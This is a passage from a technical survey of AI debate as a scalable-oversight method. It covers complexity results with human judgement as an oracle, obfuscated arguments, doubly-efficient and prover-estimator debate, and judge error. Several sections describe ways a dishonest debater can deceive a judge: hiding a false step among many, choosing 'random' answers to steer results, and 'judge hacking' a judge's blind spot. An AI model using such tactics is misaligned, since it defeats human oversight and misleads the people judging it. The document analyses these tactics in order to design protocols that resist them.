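There are about a billion texts of 30 bits. If the judge has time for 1,000 questions, the chance of asking about a typical text is about one in a million. Suppose the number of approved texts is odd, and Alice convinces the judge of this with probability above 2/3. If the oracle's answer on one typical text were reversed, the number would become even. The judge would notice only by asking about that text, so if Alice played exactly as before, she would still succeed with probability of about 2/3. A valid proof system would have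 to keep her chance below 1/3. Chang and colleagues build on this argument to prove that, with probability 1, a random oracle makes IP strictly smaller than PSPACE. Debate avoids this problem because Bob can lead the judge to the one text that matters.

They prove a similar result for coNP. One example is the claim that, among about a million documents of 20 passages each, none consists entirely of approved passages. If the oracle approves each passage with probability 1/2, the claim is true about 37% of the time. A single prover can't reliably convince the judge of such claims as the number of documents grows, because one fully approved document is too easy to miss. A debate needs only two messages. Bob names a document that he says is fully approved, Alice names a passage in it that she says is not, and the judge asks the oracle about that passage.

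Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues warn in *Relativization* against reading too much into such separations. A PSPACE machine can ask an oracle about exponentially many texts, one after another, while a judge with a prover can ask about only polynomially many in any one conversation. The separation depends on this difference in access, so it does not show whether the two classes differ without an oracle. But this difference is what matters for oversight, because people can answer only a limited number of questions.

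Chang and colleagues also show that a single prover reaches exactly PSPACE with every oracle, without the algebra, if the requirement on the judge is weak enough. The judge must accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false claims with probability below 1/2, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. Their judge runs the midpoint protocol and tosses a coin to choose which half to examine. If only one of 2ⁿ steps is false, the judge finds it with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it might need exponentially many repetitions to tell a true claim from a false one.

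Fortnow's essay offers evidence that the proof that IP equals PSPACE fails to relativise because of its algebra. The two classes are equal again if the oracle also answers questions about the extra points, such as giving −23 for the value at x = 5, y = 7. *How to Avoid Debate* uses a similar idea for computations that run in polynomial time. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at every point, one prover can convince the judge with a single query to the oracle. A database can be extended to such a polynomial because all its entries are written down, but nobody has a complete table of a person's verdicts to extend.

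### Debates that the judge reads only in part

In a probabilistically checkable debate system, an algebraic version of debate, two debaters write a transcript, and the judge tosses coins and reads only part of it. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that such debates can decide all of PSPACE even if the judge reads only a constant number of bits.

Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, studied these debates with an oracle. If the judge may read polynomially many bits, debate equals PSPACE for every oracle, and the judge doesn't need coins. But if a single limit such as n² or n³ bits applies to every problem, then with probability 1 over random oracles, the debates fail to cover even NP.

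To see why, suppose Alice claims that the person would approve at least one text of 10,000 bits. If the judge can read the whole text, the person can settle the matter at once. If the judge can read only 300 bits of what the debaters write, those bits can take only 2³⁰⁰ forms. Even if each form led the judge to ask about thousands of texts, the judge could never reach most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Encoding the text cleverly doesn't help, because the person has to see the text itself. (A random oracle approves about half of all texts, so Russell and Sundaram use a rarer property in the actual proof.)

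Debates with an oracle also need a competent opponent. Condon and colleagues found that without an oracle, debates still reach PSPACE when Bob plays at random. Russell and Sundaram show that with an oracle, a debate against a random opponent is exactly as powerful as an interactive proof, provided that the judge can read the whole transcript. Such a debate therefore falls short of PSPACE when the oracle is random.

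*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes the same loss for written proofs. The PCP theorem states that anyone with a short proof of a yes-answer can encode it so that a judge can check it by reading only three randomly chosen bits, with some chance of missing an error. This theorem also fails when human judgement is a black box, but competition between provers again makes efficient checking possible.

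### Debate, question trees and cross-examination with an oracle

The arguments for all three schemes still work if the judge can put each question to the oracle.

**Debate.** In the formula game, the debaters set the variables and the judge evaluates the formula. If the formula contains questions to a person, the judge asks them at the end, and the rest of the game stays the same. In the midpoint protocol, a step of the computation can be a question to the person. If the debaters end up disputing that step, the judge asks the question and compares the answers. The upper bound also survives, because an algorithm that searches every possible debate can query the person as an oracle too.

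**Question trees.** Trees of polynomial depth still reach exactly PSPACE, because each human in the tree can query the oracle, and so can an algorithm that simulates the tree one path at a time. Weak HCH still reaches EXP if the EXP machine asks the oracle only short questions. When the machine asks one, a human requests the question's symbols one at a time, assembles them and gets the oracle's answer, without needing to know how the oracle reached it.

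**Cross-examination** still works when human judgement is a black box. Suppose Alice claims that she can sort 2ⁿ texts into three groups so that no group contains two texts a certain person would find contradictory. This is the graph-colouring problem again, except that the judge asks the person whether the two texts Bob names contradict each other, instead of running a circuit. The same approach works for the long history of a guessing machine. If the false step involves a question to the person, the judge gets the question from the copies bit by bit and then puts it to the person.

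Two isolated provers without an opponent don't have this advantage. Chang and colleagues report that MIP is strictly smaller than NEXP relative to almost every oracle. If Alice's sorting has one bad pair among 2ⁿ texts, a judge who picks pairs at random will almost never find it. The proof of MIP = NEXP uses polynomials to spread such an error over many places, while in cross-examination Bob finds it.

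Babai and colleagues note that games with an opponent had reached NEXP before their theorem. In one such game, which they credit to Simon and Orponen, one side fixes a huge table of answers and the other chooses where to look, much as Bob does with Alice's copies. Babai and colleagues showed that random questions could replace the opponent, but this no longer works when human judgement is a black box.

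### Why the judge must be able to read the question

A computation with exponential time can ask an oracle an exponentially long question. A polynomial-time judge can't check the oracle's answer, because the judge would run out of time before it finished reading the question.

Fortnow describes how results for memory-bounded machines depend on whether the space used to write a question counts as memory. If it doesn't, a PSPACE machine can write questions of exponential length, and the theorem that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE fails, as does the result for debate. If it does, those results hold, but alternating machines with polynomial memory no longer match EXP, because an EXP machine can still write long questions and they cannot. Weak HCH has the same problem. Russell and Sundaram count the question as memory, and the results above for EXP and NEXP need a similar limit on the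 length of questions.

The debaters cannot always avoid this limit by splitting up the text. In the counting debate, the total for a range is the sum of the totals for its halves, but a person's verdict on a long text may not follow from any verdicts on its parts. A person might approve of every chapter of a book and still find that the last contradicts the first. The debaters could show the judge the two conflicting passages, but only if the person's standard for the whole book can be reduced to short questions, such as whether two passages conflict.

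*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. The aim is to show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. This works only if the debating models can set out their reasoning in steps that humans could have judged through careful analysis.

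Letting the judge use pointers removes the limit on question length in theory but not in practice, because a person given pointers to a billion pages still has to read them. Fortnow uses pointers for one type of proof checker that runs too briefly to write out a full query. The machine marks where the query starts and ends in the proof, and the oracle answers as if it had received the whole text. With this access, a theorem that had seemed not to relativise holds for every oracle. Strong HCH would need the same device to cover machines that ask questions of any length.

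### Entangled provers and unlimited tables

In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved MIP* = RE, a theorem about interactive proofs with two provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Entanglement lets the provers correlate their answers in ways that a shared plan cannot. They can convince a polynomial-time judge of any yes-answer to a problem in RE, the class of problems whose yes-answers an algorithm can eventually confirm. RE contains the halting problem, so it is larger than R. This proof also relies on algebra, so it doesn't carry over to black boxes.

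Competing debaters can reach RE with pointers instead of entanglement. Suppose Alice claims that a machine eventually stops. She commits to a table of unlimited size, with one row for each step of the machine's run and one column for each tape cell, and points to the row where the machine stops. If the machine never stops, the table must contain a mistake before that row, and Bob can point to it. The judge checks the few cells around his pointer against the machine's rules.

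Irving notes that the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial in both protocols, although the provers may have to do an unlimited amount of work beforehand. But a pointer into an unlimited table can itself be too long to read, so the judge has to trust the storage, as the humans in strong HCH do. Real computers don't have unlimited memory either. The result is mainly useful for completing the comparison:

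| Class | Protocol without an oracle | Protocol that also works with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing debaters |
| NEXP | two isolated provers | two competing debaters who can question isolated copies |
| RE | two isolated provers who share entangled particles | two competing debaters with pointers into an unlimited table |

### When one prover is enough after all

*How to Avoid Debate* looks for cases where a single prover can convince the judge despite the black box. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method works for all computations. The difficulty is that when the result depends on every oracle answer, the judge would have to check them all.

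But a computation's output doesn't always depend on every answer. *How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one of its protocols, the prover runs the whole computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers with a cryptographic hash. The prover then proves, by standard methods, that the computation gives the claimed result if those answers are right. This step needs no access to the oracle, because the answers are now part of the data. Finally, the judge checks 2/ε randomly chosen entries against the oracle.

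Suppose a computation uses 100,000 human judgements and its result can withstand changes to 1% of them. The judge checks 200 of the listed answers. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is below 14%, and the judge can reduce it further by checking more. The guarantee applies only to provers who can't break the cryptography. *How to Avoid Debate* also gives protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computation, but they take more rounds and more of the judge's time.

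Robustness is a reasonable requirement for some tasks, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a single answer may not mean much. Developers could also create robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open which realistic tasks are robust enough.

If the contract has 100,000 passages and one bad passage makes it unacceptable, 200 random checks have only a 0.2% chance of finding that passage. Asking several people about each passage would make the individual verdicts more reliable, but it wouldn't make the bad passage easier to find. In a debate, Bob can point to it directly.

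## What remains when the honest debater has limited computation

The proofs that debate reaches PSPACE, and NEXP with cross-examination, assume an honest debater who can find the flaw in an exponentially large argument. In the midpoint protocol, Bob must know which half of a 2ⁿ-step computation contains Alice's error. In the colouring debate, he must know which of exponentially many edges has the same colour at both ends. A debater with limited computation may be certain that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing where her argument goes wrong.

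Suppose her argument has 2²⁰ smallest steps, about a million, of which ten are false. If Bob picks a half at random in each of 20 rounds, he ends at a false step with probability 10/2²⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. He would need about 73,000 debates for an even chance of exposing her at least once.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that such arguments appeared in the human debates on physics that had also led to cross-examination. Cross-examination made dishonest debaters commit to one meaning, but they could still win with a precise argument because neither side could tell which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

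They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice nevertheless claims that it has no factors, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that the smallest factor seems equally likely to lie on either side. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number. He can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere. Alice can likewise say that there is a mistake somewhere in his proof that the quick test is reliable.

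Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who might see that checking a short proof is much easier than searching for factors. They also give a construction that works for any false claim F. It uses statements of the form "if P then Q", written P ⇒ Q, which are false only when P is true and Q is false. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and argues that A is true and that A ⇒ F. She supports these claims with two more unsettled statements, B and C:

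1. B ⇒ A
2. (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
3. C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
4. (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Steps 1 and 2 together imply A, and steps 3 and 4 together imply A ⇒ F, so the four steps imply F. Since F is false, at least one step must be false. In fact exactly one is, and which one depends on the facts that nobody can settle:

| A | The other statement that matters | False step |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | 1 |
| false | B is false | 2 |
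| true | C is true | 3 |
| true | C is false | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, Bob has a one in four chance of picking the false step. Alice can split every step again in the same way. After 20 levels she has about a million steps, and only one is false.

The physics debaters used a looser version of this recipe. They chose a subclaim that would be true if their answer was right and had about an even chance of being true if their answer was wrong. They then defended the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they were either defending something true or had collected so many false assumptions that they could support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

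Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these. The team wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 statements. At the most detailed level, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater.

An expert's knowledge may not help much, because it may not take the form of an argument that a layperson can follow. A physicist may trust an approach after solving hundreds of similar problems, but cannot turn that experience into a short chain of steps. Question trees have the same weakness. In a reply to a reader, the team described the equivalent problem in amplification as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. Someone who sees only the final answer may have to unpack the whole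 tree to distinguish it from a good one.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw. For that to happen, the argument must either be small compared with the available computation or remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols develop both possibilities.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (preprint 2023, ICML 2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras limit the honest debater to polynomial time but allow the dishonest debater unlimited computation. The protocol must still let the honest debater win, with a judge who does much less work than either debater. This condition formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a protocol can provably meet it.

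In the basic protocol, described under cross-examination, Alice writes out an entire computation and Bob points to a mistake. Bob runs the same computation and compares the two records. If Alice's result is false, some step doesn't follow from what she wrote before it, and Bob can find that step with about as much work as solving the problem. Alice can't hide the mistake through obfuscation, because she has to include every step and Bob can check each one.

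Up to constant factors, the bounds for a computation of T steps are:

| Computation | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed steps, memory S, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | constant |
| fixed steps, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| random steps, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

Here l is the length of a question put to people, and K measures how sensitive a random computation is to small changes. The factor log T comes from tracking a position in the record. When the computation is deterministic, the judge needs to ask people at most one question, because only the disputed step matters.

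The debaters also need answers to all the other questions in the computation, which they predict from what they have learned about human judgement. In the bounds, these predictions count as part of the debaters' work, and only the judge's questions count as human effort.

Alice may also propose a solution, such as a research plan, and then defend the computation that checks it. This extends the protocol to problems in NP, with human judgement as an oracle. The time bound assumes that honest Alice already has the solution, so it doesn't include the computation needed to find one.

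### Plausible noise and improbable results

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so in the model for random computations, human judgement returns yes with some probability. This gives a dishonest debater a new way to cheat.

Suppose a plan requires 100 independent judgements, each with an even chance of being yes, and its conclusion holds only if at least 70 are yes. That happens by chance about once in 25,000 attempts, but Alice can just write down 70 yeses. Bob can't point to a false step, because yes was a plausible answer every time. In a longer simulation, she could choose the noise at each step to steer the process towards almost any result.

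The protocol prevents this by having the debaters produce the randomness together:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next answer is yes.
2. An isolated copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47.
4. If the result is at most p, they record a yes. Otherwise they record a no.
5. If Bob thinks that p is wrong, he can stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares the share of yeses with p.

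If nobody stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides it. One honest debater makes the result of step 3 uniformly random if neither copy can see the other's number before choosing its own. This is why the protocol needs cross-examination.

For example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and states a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if close to 75% of them find one.

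A debater could misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect, and these errors might add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if every probability in human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of a final yes changes by at most Kδ.

A computation that returns yes only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out yes has a K of at least 630. If each judgement is certain to be yes, so is the result. If each probability drops to 99.9%, the probability of a final yes drops to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a change of 0.001 in each judgement changes the result by 0.63. By contrast, a computation that picks one of the 1,000 judgements at random and returns it has K = 1, because its probability of returning yes is the average of their probabilities.

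Every computation of T steps satisfies the condition if K can grow in proportion to T. But the number of the judge's questions grows as K², so the protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than √T. For a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000.

When K is small, the number of questions doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to tell whether Alice's probability is within 1/600 of the truth. To do this, the judge must ask people the disputed question about 20 million times, according to the protocol's formula. (A version verified by the proof-checking program Lean uses different constants.) The judge then reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

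### When the full argument is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the debaters can write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. An AI may reach the answer by a much shorter route, and the complete argument can be far too long to write even if it is only polynomially longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post by the same team, discusses whether this difference in length should matter. The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that one kind of computer can simulate any other with only a polynomial loss of speed. Human thought and the AI's reasoning are both computations, so a human version of the AI's argument should be at most polynomially longer.

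Suppose Alice, an AI debater, needs 1,000 steps for her argument, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person. The full explanation would take a million steps. If Alice instead wrote only her own 1,000 steps, and then explained only the one Bob picked, she would write 2,000 steps in total.

This makes obfuscation possible again. Alice can fill her record with confident answers to questions that neither debater can answer. If exactly one answer is wrong, Bob doesn't know which step to pick and may have to examine all 1,000 explanations.

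The team considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she is relying on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she lies. If she admits she doesn't know, he can use this against her claim to know the factors of other numbers.

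Bob can't always construct such a test. A cryptographic hash function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. If the question is which input produces a given output, Bob can construct a test by choosing an input and computing its output. But a proof-of-work puzzle requires an input whose output has a special form, and it is hard to produce even one example with a known solution.

A reader also objected that Alice could say she doesn't know the factors of Bob's number but still claim to know about the original number. A co-author replied that the protocol would need some proof that the two questions were similarly difficult. The team didn't know how to formulate this usefully, the co-author said, but did know of a better protocol.

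### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true. Alice, the prover, must then show that one of his estimates is wrong:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
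3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. These new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4.
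6. At the lowest level, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, and nine times out of ten he would pick a true one and lose. Here he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too high. Alice gains 0.9 points if a person finds the subclaim false and loses 0.1 if it is true. She picks the false one only a tenth of the time, so on average she gains nothing.

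An honest Alice who knows the answers does better. If Bob gives a true subclaim a 50% chance, she says this is too low and gains half a point when the judge confirms the subclaim. If Bob changes his estimates partway through the debate to avoid this, she gains from the difference between his new estimates and his earlier ones.

Code review is similar. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often still tell where bugs are likely. Bob can give the riskier parts of a program a low probability of being correct until Alice supplies convincing tests. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she has no reliable way to show that his doubts are excessive.

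Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. Later rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ measures how fragile her arguments may be. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the possible rewards after the start are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob misleads Alice early, he must lose more later than he gained.

For a tree with d levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ (1/256 in this example) on nearly all questions, against any Bob, however much computation he uses. For any strategy Alice chooses, some Bob limits her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η, so she earns more by telling the truth.

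This Bob needs more computation than Alice. If she makes q subclaims at a time, his work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ because he must track every combination of answers. For ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion, so his effort is comparable to hers only when q is small.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to find him, so training would still have to do that. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations equally likely, then corrects his estimates wherever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the truth. A limited number of corrections is enough, but making them requires the true answers.

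### Stable and unstable arguments

The protocol works for an honest Alice only if her arguments are *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is reversed with probability at most ε, the conclusion is reversed with probability at most ρε, however the reversals are correlated. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given here.

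Li and colleagues illustrate stability with claims that rest on a majority of published papers:

| What Alice claims | Errors needed to overturn the conclusion | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 66/17, or about 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 |
| all 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 |

Suppose 50 papers support the conclusion, and Bob wants to deny it. He can say that exactly one of them is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He gives each paper a 98% chance of being right, and his estimates are consistent with each other and imply that the conclusion is false. Alice knows that all 50 papers are right, but his estimate for any one paper is off by only two percentage points, so she gains almost nothing by exposing the error.

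If 66 papers support the conclusion, Bob has to say that at least 17 are wrong. On average he can give them no more than a 74% chance of being right, so at least one of his estimates is off by 26 points or more. Alice can pick that paper and earn a substantial reward.

The protocol will reject an unstable argument even if it is correct, because Bob can also use these estimates honestly against a false argument of the same form. The paper argues that this is reasonable when the evidence consists of imprecise human judgements, since a conclusion that depends on every one of 50 such judgements deserves suspicion. The restriction is a bigger problem in mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof. The paper suggests that debaters could put mathematical subclaims in a form that Lean can check and leave less precise subclaims to debate.

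The restriction also limits the protocol's usefulness for long computations. Under the midpoint protocol, Alice claims that both halves of a computation are correct. An error in either half overturns her conclusion, so ρ = 2. A computation of 2²⁰ steps has 20 levels, and multiplying a factor of 2 for each level gives 2²⁰, the total number of steps. The stability bound therefore gives no advantage over checking every step. The protocol saves work on arguments in which ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

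### An instance-optimal protocol

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Bob checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors, and she loses immediately if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the lowest level, a person decides whether Alice's answer is right.

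When the claim is that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so he picks a wrong one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. He doesn't have to know which papers are wrong or estimate how likely each one is to be right.

Some arguments require unequal probabilities. Suppose the conclusion also depends on a certain document being genuine. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. A false document would overturn the conclusion by itself, so the document gets weight 1. It would take 17 false papers to overturn it, so each of the 66 papers gets weight 1/17. The weights sum to 83/17, or about 4.9, which is the sensitivity ρ. Bob picks each subclaim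 with probability proportional to its weight, so he picks the document with probability 17/83 and each paper with probability 1/83. He has the same chance of picking an error, about 20%, whether the document is false or 17 papers are.

This calculation works for any argument. Alice's errors have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, his chance of following an error all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1/64. At that rate, the debaters would have to repeat the debate about 290 times, each ending in one human judgement, to catch a false claim with 99% probability. Checking every statement at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each level would take nearly a million judgements.

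The protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two main ways. Its guarantee against false answers holds for each question separately, rather than on average over a collection of questions. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so its theorem assumes that Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds a good response. Li and colleagues expect this to be harder to achieve in training.

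A single debate still offers little protection, because with ρ = 4 and three levels a lying Alice may win 63 times out of 64. An honest Alice always wins, so lying never improves her chances, but it may reduce them only slightly.

Li and colleagues call the protocol *instance-optimal* because it has a matching lower bound for each question, whereas ordinary lower bounds show only that some questions in a class are hard. If every split in a question's tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the human judgements at the bottom are all about different things, then any method that treats those judgements as a black box needs a number of them proportional to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the tree. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgements.

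The bound holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole tree. However they choose their m questions, there is some set of verdicts that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the probability that they examine any of that set is at most m/ρᵈ. If people's judgements differed only on that set, Bob and the judge would probably never notice that the right answer had changed.

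This bound doesn't contradict the theorem that debate reaches PSPACE, because it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, and the PSPACE theorem lets Bob consult the oracle exponentially often before he chooses where to attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol that does better with a limited Bob would have to use more than black-box answers, or perhaps exploit the limits on Alice's own computation.

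The robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate* are closely related. If a result withstands changes to 1% of the human answers, its sensitivity is at most 100, because Bob can spread his weights evenly. The paper's method works with one prover but needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice split her claims during the debate.

### The class that is left

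Suppose that for some problem the debater arguing for yes and the debater arguing for no both have polynomial-time strategies, and whichever strategy argues for the right answer beats every opponent. Running the two strategies against each other then solves the problem, because the one arguing for the right answer wins. The whole debate takes polynomial time, so the problem is in P, or in P with an oracle for human judgement if the debate uses one.

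The debaters can go a little further if Alice already has a solution that she could not have found in polynomial time. The debaters then only need to check her solution, so the problem is in NP. If the check uses random choices and may occasionally be wrong, the class is MA. Barnes and Christiano also conclude that when the debaters are limited to P, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA.

Prover-estimator debate and the protocol of Li and colleagues also fit within these limits, because honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. She can leave most of the argument unwritten, but neither protocol guarantees correct answers to questions she can't answer herself.

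Imitating the judge also covers P, so debate between limited debaters extends the reachable complexity class little or not at all, but it does save human effort. Labelling one example for imitation might take a million human judgements, while doubly-efficient debate needs only one. For PSPACE-complete problems such as the formula game, nobody knows a polynomial-time way to choose winning moves. The judge can still check whether the formula is true at the end of the game, but the winner may be the debater who played better rather than the one who was right.

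## What the judge must get right, and how much the judge must read

The theorems assume a judge who runs whatever polynomial-time algorithm the problem needs, never makes a mistake, has time to read the whole transcript, and follows a rule that both debaters already know. Human judges don't fully meet any of these conditions, so even a debate between perfect players can go wrong.

### Polynomial time at human speed

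Suppose an algorithm takes n³ steps on a question of n symbols, and a person carries out one step per second. A question of 10 symbols takes about 17 minutes, one of 100 symbols takes 12 days, and one of 1,000 symbols, the length of a long paragraph, takes 32 years. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps also needs about 17 minutes for 10 symbols. So whether an algorithm runs in polynomial or exponential time hardly matters at the sizes people can work through by hand.

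The definition of P also ignores constant factors. An algorithm that takes a billion steps per symbol runs in polynomial time, but no person could finish even one symbol. A problem can also be in P without anyone knowing a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Testing whether a number is prime was always in P, but nobody proved it until 2002, when Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena gave a deterministic polynomial-time test.

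The theorems still describe how the work grows. Counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰ takes 200 rounds of debate instead of 100, with any judge who can check a sum and test whether one number is prime. Results about what debate can't solve also apply to human judges more readily than results about what it can. If debate can't solve a problem even with a tireless, error-free judge, a slower judge won't help unless that judge knows something the algorithm doesn't.

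### One blind spot

The counting debate ends with a single number, and the judge's verdict on that number decides the outcome. Suppose the judge mistakes 91, which is 7 × 13, for a prime but tests every other number correctly. There are 31 primes up to 128, and Alice claims 32.

Alice gives the correct count for every range that doesn't contain 91 and adds one to the count for every range that does, so her sums always add up. She says there are 18 primes up to 64, which is correct, and 14 from 65 to 128, which is one too many. If Bob attacks a range without 91, she can answer truthfully from then on and win. If he follows the false counts, he reaches 91 after seven rounds, the judge accepts it as prime, and Alice wins.

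If Alice claims 31, the true answer, she loses. Bob attacks the half that contains 91 in every round, until she has to say that 91 is not prime and the judge wrongly rules against her. With optimal play, the debate produces the count the judge would reach by testing every number, including the mistake. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, one wrong verdict among more than 10³⁰ still decides the outcome. A judge who tested a random number up to 128 would pick 91 less than 1% of the time, but a debater who benefits from the mistake can make every debate end at 91.

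In this example, an extra round would help, because Bob could ask the judge to multiply 7 by 13. The dangerous errors are those that no explanation corrects. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares them to software bugs that a debater learns to exploit, and recommends studying whether debate "fails gracefully" as judges depart from the ideal. The counting debate does not fail gracefully. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call exploiting a judge's errors in this way "judge hacking". Training may well encourage it because, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes, convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task.

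### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Irving proposes a rule for dealing with errors when nobody knows where they are. He models human judgement as an oracle whose answer to a question may vary each time it is asked. Asking several times corrects for random errors. A systematic error recurs every time, so the debate has to reach its conclusion without depending on that question.

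Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob may then choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If Alice's case depends on the judge's mistakes, Bob can choose the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold after any such change.

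Suppose Bob may rewrite one answer in the debate about primes up to 128. Alice can no longer win with 32, because Bob can correct the mistaken verdict that 91 is prime. She can't win with the true answer, "exactly 31", either, because Bob can leave the mistake in place and the judge will count 32. But she can win with "at least 31", because Bob can lower the judge's count of 32 by only one. The rule protects against false answers by excluding conclusions that depend on very few judgements, much as requiring stable arguments does for debaters with limited computation.

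The judge's error rate depends heavily on μ. If μ gives every number up to 128 the same weight, the judge is wrong on only 1/128 of questions. But if trained debaters steer every debate to 91, the judge is wrong on every question that comes up. Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and the questions that debaters bring to them. A low error rate on the first kind is weak evidence of a low error rate on the second. Developers can observe the second kind by recording trained debaters, but it remains an assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

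Bob's set may also be far too large to write down. Irving uses the same trick as cross-examination:

1. The debaters receive the question.
2. Developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
3. They draw sample questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects no more than a fraction ε of them.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may replace it.

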